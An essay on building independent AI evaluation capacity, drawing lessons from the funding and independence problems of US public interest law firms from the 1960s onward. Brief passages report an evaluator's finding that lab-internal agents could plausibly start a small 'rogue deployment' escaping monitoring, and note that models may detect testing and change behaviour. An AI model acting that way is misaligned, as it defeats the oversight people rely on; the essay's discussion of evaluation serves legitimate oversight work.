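# Building independent AI evaluation capacity outside the labs: lessons from public interest law

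## What independent evaluators depend on, and what public interest law is

Independent AI evaluators test AI systems, or check the safety practices of the companies that build them, without belonging to those companies. They focus mostly on the frontier labs, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. METR, an American nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which started in London, are among the best-known evaluators. Their work means that governments and the public don't have to rely only on a lab's own claims about what its systems can do. But evaluators depend heavily on the labs, which own the systems and hold most of the information about them.

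Some American lawyers faced a comparable problem in the late 1960s. They wanted to represent consumers, poor people and people living with pollution against companies and government agencies that could afford all the lawyers and experts they needed. These clients could pay little or nothing, so the lawyers had to find money elsewhere and built a new type of organisation to do so. Their field became known as public interest law. It has lasted, though it is still small. *The Future of Public Interest Law* (Cummings, 2011) estimates that public interest lawyers, including lawyers for the poor, made up about 0.7% of American lawyers in the mid-1970s and 1.3% in 2004.

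### What an evaluator does

An AI evaluation tests a system, or examines evidence about it, to find out what the system can do and how safely its developer handles it. One kind is the capability test. METR, for instance, gives models software tasks that skilled people have already been timed on, and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

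A safeguard test checks the protections around a model. An evaluator might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, or test whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, could do damage inside a lab without the lab's monitoring catching them. METR studied the second problem in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

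Evaluators also review the labs' own arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and its weaker models, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR asked for the questions and found problems with them. The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so a respondent who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer, and Anthropic had gone back to those five to clarify what they meant. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the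 Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. The reviewers relied instead on METR's own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of science.

The questionnaire was not public, so a reader with only the published report could have objected to the small sample but could not have known exactly how Anthropic had worded the questions or framed the survey.

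### What the work requires

METR's exercise with the four companies gives a fair idea of what independent evaluators depend on. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Each also supplied confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. For an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had drawn on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

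Running a frontier model on long tasks also takes a lot of computing power, which outsiders usually buy from the lab by the token (a small chunk of text). METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but takes free tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff. Confidentiality makes the pool harder to use, because not every evaluator may see all the information. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of sensitivity, and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with.

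An evaluator can do without most of this by testing a model after its release, as any customer could. METR has rarely done so. Of the fifteen model evaluations that METR lists, twelve were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model falls short. Some of the worst harm could happen while a lab is using a model internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which no test of the model will reveal. And models may notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo was moving towards work inside the labs when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The second reason, at least, is hard to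 dispute, because nobody can judge a lab's monitoring without seeing it.

### Four questions about independence

Kalkar and colleagues argue that labs currently decide most of what happens in an evaluation: what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays and what gets released. An evaluator may be independent of a lab in one of these respects but not in another, so calling it "independent" is not very informative. It helps to ask separately who can cut off its funding, who controls its access, where its staff come from and go next, and who decides what it publishes.

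An evaluator has a financial stake in a lab if it receives fees from the lab, holds shares in it, or relies on it for free computing power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

A lab can restrict access even after promising it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access to evaluate safety. OpenAI set the terms of the pilot programme that followed, which appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

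Staff ties are harder to see because no contract records them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that admission and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, for example, would normally have a conflict of interest. The comparison is severe given how few people can do the work, and that shortage explains the ties. But the ties can still do harm, because people who share friends and a view of which risks matter may overlook the same things.

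Anthropic checked the review of the staff survey before release and had the right to redact parts of it or veto its publication, but did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

A later case shows how an evaluator can do well on one question and badly on another. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took no fee, so Anthropic had no payment to withhold, and its access was unusually deep. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely. However, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help competing developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and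 could not discuss. Readers therefore got METR's conclusions and an honest account of the gaps, but they had to trust METR for much of the reasoning. The tests of DeepSeek's models had the opposite weakness, since DeepSeek could not have blocked any of the findings but METR saw nothing of what went on inside the company.

### Public interest law and the market failure behind it

Public interest law is legal work that organisations set up for the purpose do for groups or interests that cannot pay market rates. Trubek (2011), in *Public Interest Law*, describes the typical organisation as a nonprofit law firm with full-time lawyers, charitable tax status and funding from sources other than its clients. Some clients are poor, while others are not but have interests that Halpern (1976), in *Public Interest Law*, calls "so diffuse that they are outside the normal marketplace for legal services".

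The economists and lawyers Burton Weisbrod, Joel Handler and Neil Komesar gave the standard account of that second group in *Public Interest Law: An Economic and Institutional Analysis* (1978). They treated it as a market failure, in which people acting sensibly on their own end up without something worth more to them than it costs.

In a hypothetical case, a power company can save $2 million by leaving a filter off a new plant. The soot would cost each of the 200,000 people living downwind $30 in cleaning and medicine, or $6 million in all, so the filter is well worth fitting. A government agency has to approve the plant, and a lawyer and an air-quality expert would charge $100,000, or fifty cents a resident, to argue for the filter. No single resident will spend $100,000 to save $30, and finding and persuading all 200,000 to contribute may well cost more than fifty cents each. Residents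 who give nothing would also get the cleaner air, so each does best by leaving the neighbours to pay.

The company, by contrast, is a single party with $2 million at stake, so it can reasonably spend several hundred thousand dollars on its own lawyers and experts. The agency hears only the company's side and approves the plant without the filter, which leaves the company and the residents together $4 million worse off.

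American lawyers take some cases for a share of the winnings, which works when a win brings in money, but winning a filter brings in none. The company wouldn't normally cover the legal bill either, because under the American rule each side pays its own lawyers whoever wins. Someone outside the dispute therefore has to pay, and Halpern suggests government, private philanthropy or the legal profession itself.

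The Ford Foundation, which was then funding many of the new firms, also funded the Weisbrod study. According to Trubek, it gave $500,000, a very large sum in 1972, specifically to obtain a theoretical justification for its support. This is a reason to be cautious about the book's case studies, which found that the firms' work produced better public policy, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the filter.

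The arithmetic doesn't determine who speaks for the residents. A paying client can dismiss a lawyer who argues for the wrong thing, but a subsidy removes that check. David Trubek recounts two early criticisms of this problem. The legal scholar Richard Stewart called the new representatives self-appointed and unaccountable, and Trubek himself, in a largely friendly review, noted that lawyers whose clients did not pay were free to pursue their own politics.

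Most of the economic argument applies to AI evaluation. Knowing whether a new model is dangerous would benefit almost everyone a little, but hardly anyone enough to pay for the test. The lab is the obvious party with both the money and a large stake in the result.

Subsidised lawyers existed before the term "public interest law". Legal aid societies, charities that gave poor people free help with problems such as unpaid wages and evictions, dated back to the 1870s. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, defended free speech and other constitutional rights. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which Thurgood Marshall founded in 1940, fought racial segregation through a planned series of lawsuits, including the one in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954. The federal government began funding lawyers for poor people in 1965. Some of this work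 met opposition, including from other lawyers. Southern states accused the Legal Defense Fund of breaching professional ethics, Cummings notes, and many local bar associations opposed the federally funded lawyers as competition.

### Where the two fields differ

A public interest lawyer does not need a company's permission to oppose it in court. A state licence entitles the lawyer to appear in that state's courts, and the company has no say in who represents the other side. If the case gets past its first stages, discovery rules require both parties to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A company can ask for secrecy, but a judge decides whether to grant it.

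Evaluators have very little of this. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations typically happen when a lab opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them. Even embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, are there at its invitation. In the exercise with four companies, METR let any participant withdraw silently at any point before it had approved the use of its confidential information, which no defendant in a lawsuit can do. A law that California passed in September 2026 lets the state designate qualified evaluators but doesn't require developers to give them access.

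The other large difference between lawyers and evaluators is how they are supposed to use evidence. Lawyers are advocates who present one side as strongly as the rules allow, knowing that an opponent will attack their case and a judge or agency will decide. Evaluators are supposed to be impartial, which Kalkar and colleagues take to mean starting without a preferred finding. On their account, evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views do not determine the result in advance.

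Evaluators need to be impartial, which makes the choice of funder more delicate for them than for public interest lawyers. A foundation that cares about clean air can pay a lawyer to fight for it, and nobody is misled. If a donor with strong views about AI pays an evaluator, readers may reasonably question the findings, even when the work is sound. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and effort into the dangers of AI. An environmental lawyer could ignore a similar charge, but an evaluator has to answer it, often without being able to show the confidential evidence that might settle the matter.

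## The law firms the Ford Foundation funded, 1967 to 1980

Foundation grants were the new public interest law firms' largest source of income, and the main donor was the Ford Foundation, a New York charity endowed by the car-making family. Ford came to this field through its grants on poverty and race. In the early 1960s it paid for legal help as part of a programme against urban poverty, and in 1965 it helped set up a centre that brought test cases over welfare benefits. Its giving changed sharply under McGeorge Bundy, who became president in 1966 and thought the law should be an active force for social change. *Rights into Action* (Hershkoff and Hollander, 2000) reports that minority rights groups received 2.5% of Ford's annual giving in 1960 and 36.5% in 1968. Ford published this history itself, which makes the book's praise of the foundation less useful than its figures.

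Between 1968 and 1972 Ford gave start-up money to seven new civil rights groups. One was the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF), which received $2.2 million over five years. The others included the Native American Rights Fund, the Puerto Rican Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Women's Law Fund.

Ford also supported firms that worked mainly on the environment, consumer protection and the conduct of government agencies. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015) names six that started between 1967 and 1971 and drew most of their money from Ford. They were the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP), the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund and two California firms, Public Advocates and the Center for Law in the Public Interest.

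Ford was not the first funder of every firm it supported. Halpern, who helped found CLASP, recalls that its four lawyers worked rent-free for the first six months in a house one of them owned, with the photocopier on the kitchen table. They nearly gave up several times. A few smaller, bolder foundations gave CLASP its first grants. Ford made a major grant only after a year, when the lawyers had already won early rulings in two prominent cases.

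The firms were small. In 1975, Weisbrod, Handler and Komesar surveyed the field for their Ford-funded study, identifying 86 organisations and studying 72. In *The Organization of Public Interest Practice*, Nielsen and Albiston (2006) compared those results with their own 2004 survey. The 72 groups employed 478 lawyers, an average of about seven each, and nearly a third of the groups had only one or two lawyers. Two-fifths had annual budgets of $523,000 or less in 2004 dollars. Foundations, including Ford, supplied 42% of the groups' income.

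Other counts differ because people chose different groups to count. Halpern, counting only the new firms, thought they never had more than a few dozen lawyers between them. Trubek reports that lawyers created ninety tax-exempt firms within ten years, a figure she takes from *Balancing the Scales of Justice* (1976). The Council for Public Interest Law, the firms' own trade association, produced that report partly to raise money for them. By any of these counts, the firms were tiny compared with the companies and agencies they opposed. Halpern admits that some of the grander names were "facades behind which two or three relatively inexperienced lawyers stood".

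### The Alaska pipeline and DDT

The first cases went well partly because government agencies hadn't expected citizens to challenge them. The agencies were used to complaints from the industries they regulated, and often hadn't kept records good enough to satisfy a judge.

In April 1970 environmental groups obtained a court order that temporarily stopped the Department of the Interior from issuing permits for oil companies to build a pipeline across Alaska. By Halpern's account, the department had made barely a token assessment of the environmental effects, which a new law required it to assess. It had also ignored an older law, the Mineral Leasing Act, which limited how wide a strip of public land a pipeline could occupy. The department spent almost two more years on the environmental questions and decided the pipeline plan was acceptable. The federal appeals court in Washington then ruled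 that the permit still broke the Mineral Leasing Act.

The oil companies lobbied Congress heavily for a bill to allow the pipeline, while the environmental groups had to hold back because tax law restricted lobbying by charities. The Senate tied, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote for construction. The lawyers had delayed the pipeline by more than three years and forced a much closer look at its effects, but they couldn't stop it. The later stages of the case alone took more than 4,000 hours of lawyers' time.

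The DDT case depended more on science. Scientists and a lawyer on Long Island had founded EDF in 1967 after fighting the local use of DDT, a pesticide that harmed birds and other wildlife. In 1969 public interest lawyers assembled the research on DDT's dangers and petitioned the Department of Agriculture to begin proceedings to cancel its registration, which would take it off the market. The department had no process for handling citizen petitions, and this one stayed on the desk of the Secretary of Agriculture's secretary.

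The lawyers went to the appeals court, which decided that environmental groups could petition the department and challenge a refusal in court. It also held that the scientific evidence was strong enough to require the government to start the procedure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had by then taken over pesticide regulation, held hearings for seven months and concluded that DDT's registrations should be canceled. The appeals court upheld that decision in December 1973, four years after the petition.

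The lawyers obtained a right to be heard, and the scientific evidence legally obliged the government to act, but neither would have been much use without the other. The scientists could also study DDT in birds without the manufacturers' permission, an advantage that AI evaluators often lack.

Experts were still hard to find. Companies employed scientists and engineers and could hire more. Public interest lawyers usually had to ask for free help from people who neither consulted for industry nor hoped to. Some scientists had set up their own organisations, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, to check what government experts said. In 1972 a lawyer at Public Advocates wrote to Sanford Jaffe, one of the Ford officials in charge of the grants, about how such "public interest science" could support the law firms.

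NRDC built more of its own technical knowledge than most firms did. Its lawyers continuously followed the EPA's work on clean air standards, learned the subject, and got to know both outside consultants and the agency's staff. Halpern thought any firm needed a core group working on one agency this way. Most firms could only respond to crises, and they risked losing their knowledge of a subject when a case ended.

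### What Ford and the tax authorities required

Ford's stated policy was to fund organisations rather than particular cases, and to let the organisations choose their lawsuits. Hershkoff and Hollander describe the policy as still in force in 2000. But Ford did care who supervised the lawyers, and it appointed an advisory committee of four former presidents of the American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers. The firms' litigation committees reviewed proposed lawsuits before the staff could file them. CLASP recruited respected trustees with the help of Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice.

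Ford had reason to be careful, since Congress had tightened the law on foundations in 1969, partly in reaction to Ford's own grants, and suing the government with charitable money was bound to attract more attention. A cautious supervising committee could turn down a good case because it would offend powerful people. But the supervision also gave the firms some protection, because when a company complained to Ford about a lawsuit, Ford could answer that independent lawyers had approved it. An AI evaluator could use an outside review board in much the same way, provided the donor didn't choose its members.

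The most serious threat to the firms' funding came from the government. In the autumn of 1970, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) unexpectedly issued a ruling that in effect suspended the tax exemption of public interest law groups. Donors could deduct gifts to exempt charities from their taxable income, and foundations gave most of their grants to such charities. Without the exemption, most of the firms would soon have run out of money.

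Politicians with very different views objected, including Gerald Ford, then a congressman. After six weeks the IRS gave way and accepted that public interest law was a charitable activity. Trubek counts this as one of the movement's early successes because the IRS's definition covered all "underrepresented interests", which let many more groups qualify. Business-backed firms soon used the definition too.

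The IRS required exempt firms to represent a broad public interest rather than a private one, and to have their policies set by a board that their litigators did not control. The firms also had to report each year on their cases and explain how the cases benefited the public. These rules partly addressed the complaint that the lawyers were accountable to nobody, but they made the firms accountable to the tax authorities rather than to the people they represented.

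Two other restrictions hurt the firms more. The limits on lobbying left them vulnerable whenever an opponent could take a case to Congress, as the oil companies did. The IRS also said that exempt firms could accept fees only under rules it had yet to write. Courts were by then ordering some losing defendants to pay large sums to public interest lawyers, and exempt firms could not safely take that money. The IRS did not settle the matter until 1975.

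A delay by the IRS could be as damaging as a refusal. The Center on Corporate Responsibility grew out of a campaign that used General Motors' shareholder meetings to challenge the company over pollution, safety and the treatment of minorities. The IRS failed to act on the centre's application for tax exemption, though it never showed that the centre had broken the law. By the time a federal court ordered the agency to grant the exemption, Halpern writes, the centre was "moribund".

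### MALDEF and the choice of cases

Ford could influence the kind of work its grantees did while leaving individual lawsuits to them. *Trial by fire* (2018), a study of MALDEF's first five years based on its own and foundations' records, describes how Mexican American activists pressed MALDEF's lawyers to represent people in their communities, while Ford insisted on law reform, meaning cases that would change the rules for everyone. The lawyers could not satisfy both, and MALDEF did what Ford wanted. In 1970, again under pressure from Ford, it moved its headquarters from San Antonio to San Francisco and changed its leadership.

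Ford had a reasonable case for its preference. A handful of lawyers could spend all their time on evictions and unpaid wages in one city without changing the underlying law, while a single ruling might help people who never met a MALDEF lawyer. But the activists had chosen differently, and unlike Ford, they couldn't cut off MALDEF's income. The study treats the episode as evidence that donors can affect how minority political interests are represented.

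It is also hard to reconcile with Ford's account of itself as a donor that left strategy to others. Both can be accurate if "strategy" means how a case is conducted. A grantee that may choose any law reform lawsuit is free only within limits that someone else set. The same would be true of an AI evaluator whose donor never interfered with a test but paid only for tests of one kind of danger.

### Did the Garland Fund redirect the NAACP?

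The fullest argument that donors can take over a legal campaign is about an earlier donor, the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a young American who disapproved of inherited wealth, refused a million-dollar inheritance in 1919. Roger Baldwin, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and put it into a fund for radical causes. The fund began work in 1922 and over the next decade became the biggest donor to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading civil rights organisation.

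Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the fund moved the NAACP away from its campaign against lynching and other racist violence and towards the fight against segregated schools. She calls this "movement capture", meaning that private donors use their money to press an organisation into changing its priorities. She sees the danger as greatest when the organisation is young or short of money and has few other donors.

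At first the fund only answered applications. Garland had told Baldwin that the directors must not try to control the policy of any group they supported. The fund's first grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid for publicity for a bill against lynching. The NAACP then won *Moore v. Dempsey* in 1923, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. The NAACP's leaders thought more progress against violence was within reach.

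In 1924, James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the fund's board, wrote a report for the fund with five recommendations. The first was continued support for the campaign against lynching, and the last was help in getting a fair share of public school money.

In May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and decided to design its own projects. Johnson and two white directors, Morris Ernst and Lewis Gannett, sat on a committee that proposed an NAACP legal campaign costing around $300,000. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. By the spring of 1930 the committee had dropped that item and cut the plan to $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing.

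Francis relies heavily on letters from those weeks. Ernst scolded Walter White of the NAACP for being slow to send cost estimates. White complained that he, Johnson and a colleague did not know what Ernst had in mind, and added that if Ernst would tell them, "I will give you what you want". When White sent a draft, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship". Earlier historians had treated White's memorandum as proof that the school campaign was the NAACP's own idea.

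Francis also counted references to violence, labour, education and voting in the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Violence came up most often in every year until 1931, after which references to education rose sharply.

The older view is that the NAACP and the Garland Fund were partners. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had already used $5,000 from the fund to study the gap in spending between Black and white schools, and had called for a campaign. The political scientist Steven Teles offers a more general explanation, that organisations adjust their plans to the money available in order to survive. The historian John Fabian Witt has debated Francis in an exchange that Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) announced under the title "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?" Witt returned to the argument in *ten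 arguments in radical fund part 2* (2025), where he connects it to a wider suspicion that donors can "coopt and derail the movements they sustain".

Several facts in Francis's account support the idea of a strategy. The NAACP had a man on the fund's board and on the committee that wrote the plan. The fund also changed its priorities. In 1924 Baldwin had ranked the labour movement first and the protection of minorities third, yet six years later the directors voted six to five to commit $100,000 to an NAACP legal campaign. But the Depression destroyed much of the fund's wealth, and the board approved only $10,000, with a possible $10,000 later. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, made the final decision to concentrate on schools because he thought the sum too small for two national campaigns. The NAACP also kept lobbying for an anti-lynching law through the 1930s, so the change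 was clearer in its lawsuits than in its work as a whole.

Francis answers that talk of strategy hides the inequality between the Garland Fund and the NAACP. Before the fund's grant, no foundation had given to the NAACP, and no individual had given it $1,000 or more. The joint committee that oversaw the grant had three members from the fund and two from the NAACP. Johnson and White objected politely, but they could not afford to lose the grant. She also points out that Du Bois distrusted grants that left a white-run foundation in partial control, and that the final plan excluded his magazine.

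The letters are strong evidence that Ernst shaped the plan and that White resented it. It is less certain what the NAACP would have done without Ernst's influence, because nobody else was offering to pay for a large legal campaign against lynching. The NAACP may have had to choose between his campaign and a much smaller one. The campaign he helped to shape led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a donor can do a great deal of good while influencing a grantee's plans.

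The most telling change came in May 1929, when the fund's directors began designing projects themselves rather than answering applications. Until then, the NAACP had decided what to ask for. Now it was responding to the directors' ideas, and it had no other large donor to approach. Most AI evaluators are also young organisations with few possible donors, so it matters a good deal who writes the first draft of their plans.

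### Ford's withdrawal

Many of the firms had begun as experiments that were not expected to last. By the mid-1970s their founders could see that foundations would not support them indefinitely. Some lawyers had doubted from the start that the funding would last and had set up ordinary partnerships for citizens' groups that could pay modest fees, but they found too few clients.

Ford sponsored a conference in San Diego on how to pay for public interest law. One proposal was a national fund, endowed by foundations and the legal profession, that would give grants to individual lawyers as well as organisations and lend money for large trials. Halpern liked the idea but warned against making the fund the only source of money. Even well-meaning directors would have to choose between lawyers for poor people, criminal defendants and conservation groups, and those they turned down would have nobody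 else to fund them.

*Balancing the Scales of Justice* set out a broader plan, funded by foundations, the legal profession, government and court-awarded fees. David Trubek, reviewing it in 1977, called its financing utopian because it expected too much from foundations and lawyers. He had good reason, since few bar associations had followed those in Beverly Hills, Boston and Philadelphia in paying for public interest firms out of members' dues. Large corporate firms had started programmes of free work when young lawyers were hard to recruit, but Halpern reports that many of these lost momentum once jobs became scarce and the firms no longer needed them to attract recruits.

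Ford's budget shrank in the recession of the 1970s. Franklin Thomas, who became its president in 1979, concentrated its American legal work on civil rights, legal services for poor people and helping disadvantaged groups speak for themselves. Public interest law became a means to those ends rather than "an end in and of itself", as a former Ford official put it to Hershkoff and Hollander. Ford kept supporting civil rights groups such as MALDEF, which fitted the new aims. Around the end of the decade it wound down its general support for the environmental and consumer firms because its priorities had changed, although the firms had not failed, at least by the standards Ford had set for them.

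The surveys of 1975 and 2004 give an idea of what replaced foundation money across the field.

| Share of public interest law groups' income | 1975 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 42% | 21% |
| Federal government | 8% | 21% |
| State and local government | 1% | 28% |

These figures do not cover the same organisations over time. The first survey covered what its researchers considered the core of the field, while Nielsen and Albiston drew a random sample from a much wider list that included many legal aid offices, so some of the shift towards government reflects who was in the sample. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less money, because budgets had grown much faster than inflation by 2004, when the average group had thirteen lawyers, up from seven.

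Nielsen and Albiston found that a group's funding was closely related to its work. About a quarter of the groups in 2004 received money from the Legal Services Corporation, the federal body that pays for civil legal aid. Those groups averaged about 32 lawyers, compared with eight in the others, and spent 83% of their effort on direct legal services, compared with 55%. Groups that handle everyday problems for poor clients are more likely to seek government money, but the money also restricts their work. Since 1996, groups that take it have been barred from lobbying and from bringing class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people. These larger groups are therefore less free than the others to challenge the rules that affect poor people.

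In *Funding the Cause* (2014), a later paper from the same research, lawyers reported that restrictions on their funding made it harder to negotiate good settlements, achieve wider change and represent vulnerable communities. They had an interest in fewer restrictions, but at least the first complaint is easy to believe, because an opponent who knows that a group cannot bring a class action has less reason to settle.

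### Which firms lasted

Several of the best-known firms survived the loss of Ford's general support. EDF had begun recruiting members early, which also gave it people on whose behalf it could sue. NRDC built a large membership too, and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund could draw on supporters of the Sierra Club, an old conservation group. A member who gives $25 a year has almost no influence alone, and thousands of members are unlikely to leave at once over one lawsuit. But they may leave over several years if a group works on subjects that don't interest them, so members also influence the choice of work, though less strongly than a single foundation can.

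MALDEF survived without making this change, at least to the same degree. *Trial by fire* describes it as primarily dependent on Ford. This served MALDEF well because Ford's priorities continued to match its own, but it left Ford to decide whether the funding would continue.

Firms that worked on less popular subjects had a harder time. In 1975, 6% of the groups surveyed worked only on reforming the media, for example by challenging the licences of broadcasters that ignored or insulted Black audiences. In 2004 Nielsen and Albiston found none. Groups devoted to any single issue fell from 29% to 7%. The two samples differ, so these figures don't prove that the missing groups closed, and some probably merged or took on other subjects. Still, the decline fits what Halpern had expected. Environmental groups had relatively prosperous supporters who cared strongly about particular places. He asked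 who would ever organise to make sure that drugs were properly regulated, which affects nearly everyone but which few people think about until something goes wrong. Testing AI systems is closer to drug regulation than to saving a wilderness, so an evaluator that hopes to rely on small donations will face the same difficulty.

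## Business-funded law firms that also claimed the public interest

From 1973, American companies and business groups helped set up their own nonprofit law firms. These firms copied the form of those the Ford Foundation had funded, took the same tax exemption, and said that they too spoke for people whom nobody else represented. But the reasoning that justified public interest law implied that a large company doesn't need a charity to represent it, because it has enough at stake to pay its own lawyers.

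In August 1971 Lewis Powell, a lawyer whom President Nixon would soon nominate to the Supreme Court, wrote a memorandum to the US Chamber of Commerce warning of a "broad attack" on the American economic system. He thought liberal lawyers had understood the courts better than business had, and he urged companies to pay for lawsuits of their own. Southworth (2025) reports in *Conservative Legal Advocacy Organizations and Constitutional Change in the Roberts Court* that business leaders received the memo enthusiastically and worked with lawyers to found dozens of groups.

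### The Pacific Legal Foundation

The Pacific Legal Foundation, the earliest of these firms, opened in Sacramento, California, in March 1973 with a budget of $177,000. *The Other Rights Revolution* (Decker, 2008) traces it to the grievances of two men. Ronald Zumbrun, an aide to Governor Ronald Reagan, had watched legal aid lawyers and civil liberties groups tie up Reagan's welfare cuts in court. J. Simon Fluor, who ran a construction company that built pipelines and oil rigs, objected to environmental lawsuits that delayed projects such as the Alaska pipeline. Zumbrun became the firm's legal director and Fluor chaired its board.

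At first Zumbrun shaped the firm's work more than Fluor did. His list of subjects put welfare first and the environment third. The firm's first seven lawyers had all worked for the state of California on the welfare dispute. Zumbrun hoped to earn part of the firm's income by helping governments defend their decisions, and Illinois hired the firm to help find fathers who owed child support. But in 1974 Californians elected a Democratic governor, Jerry Brown, who did not want to employ Reagan's former lawyers. The firm turned increasingly to suing government agencies over regulation.

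Pacific borrowed its opponents' methods. When the EPA refused to let foresters spray DDT on a moth that was killing trees, the firm sued under the same environmental law that had helped delay the Alaska pipeline, arguing that the agency had a duty to save the trees. In 1979 it opposed a $350 million plan to stop Los Angeles from dumping sewage in the ocean. The firm's real objection was the cost, but its lawyers argued in court that whales and pelicans fed on marine life that the sewage nourished.

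### The regional firms and their donors

By 1978 an umbrella group, the National Legal Center for the Public Interest, had created six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington. Its chairman, J. Robert Fluor, who also chaired the Fluor construction company, told the New York Times that business interests had given about $500,000 to establish the network (Lindsey 1978). The head of the Atlanta firm said its continuing support came from companies, charitable foundations and individuals, including small businessmen. *Landmark Legal Foundation*, a hostile profile of the Kansas City firm by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, lists Exxon and Texaco among that firm's early funders.

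James Watt, president of the Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver, told Lindsey, "We're not broad-based, we're narrow-based", and named free enterprise, private property and individual liberty as the firm's principles.

The firms' boards had power over their work. Pacific's board set policy and also approved cases. The IRS's rule that litigators must not control the board made sense as a check on lawyers, but when business leaders sat on the board, the rule let those leaders decide which lawsuits the firm would bring.

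### Houck's study and the firms' defence

Oliver Houck, a law professor, made the most detailed case against the firms in "With Charity for All", published in the Yale Law Journal in 1984. He wrote that they "were created, funded, and remain largely directed by leaders of American business corporations", and he compared their cases with their donors' interests. He argued that much of their work had a weak claim to charitable status.

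The argument depends on the IRS's test, under which a public interest law firm could keep its tax exemption if it worked on issues where the people affected did not have enough money at stake to hire a lawyer. Decker describes a Pacific case that challenged the rezoning of land belonging to the San Diego Gas and Electric Company. That case seems to fail the test, because an electricity company can afford a lawyer.

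Houck's claims about the firms' founders and donors were well supported. Hassler and O'Connor (1986), in *Woodsy Witchdoctors versus Judicial Guerrillas*, cite his data as evidence that large corporations created or continued to support many of the firms. But a match between a donor's interest and a case is harder to interpret. If a firm's donors include oil, mining and electricity companies, almost any lawsuit against an environmental rule will help one of them, even if the lawyers never considered the donors when they chose it. Companies also tend to give to lawyers who already agree with them. A high rate of matches would therefore show that the firms' work helped their donors, but not that the donors directed it.

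Companies gained more from the reputation of the law firms they funded than from any tax benefit, since a judge or journalist might be more sympathetic to a public interest group than to an oil company. Some liberals called the firms a tax dodge, but a company can usually deduct its own lawyers' bills as a business expense too.

The firms replied that liberal groups spoke for minorities with unusual views, while most Americans wanted low taxes, jobs and cheap goods. They could also point to clients who were not corporations, such as Viktoria Consiglio, a bookkeeper who had spent an inheritance on a plot above the ocean and could not get permission to build a one-bedroom house there. California's Coastal Commission, which protects the shoreline, objected that the house would block the view from a highway. Consiglio had already run up large legal bills when the Pacific Legal Foundation took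 her case.

In *Public Interest Law in the 1990s* (Zumbrun, 1989), a speech to a conservative research institute, the founder defended Pacific's finances. He said that about half of its income came from foundations, and about a quarter each from companies and individuals. He also said that large companies gave more money every year to liberal firms than to conservative ones.

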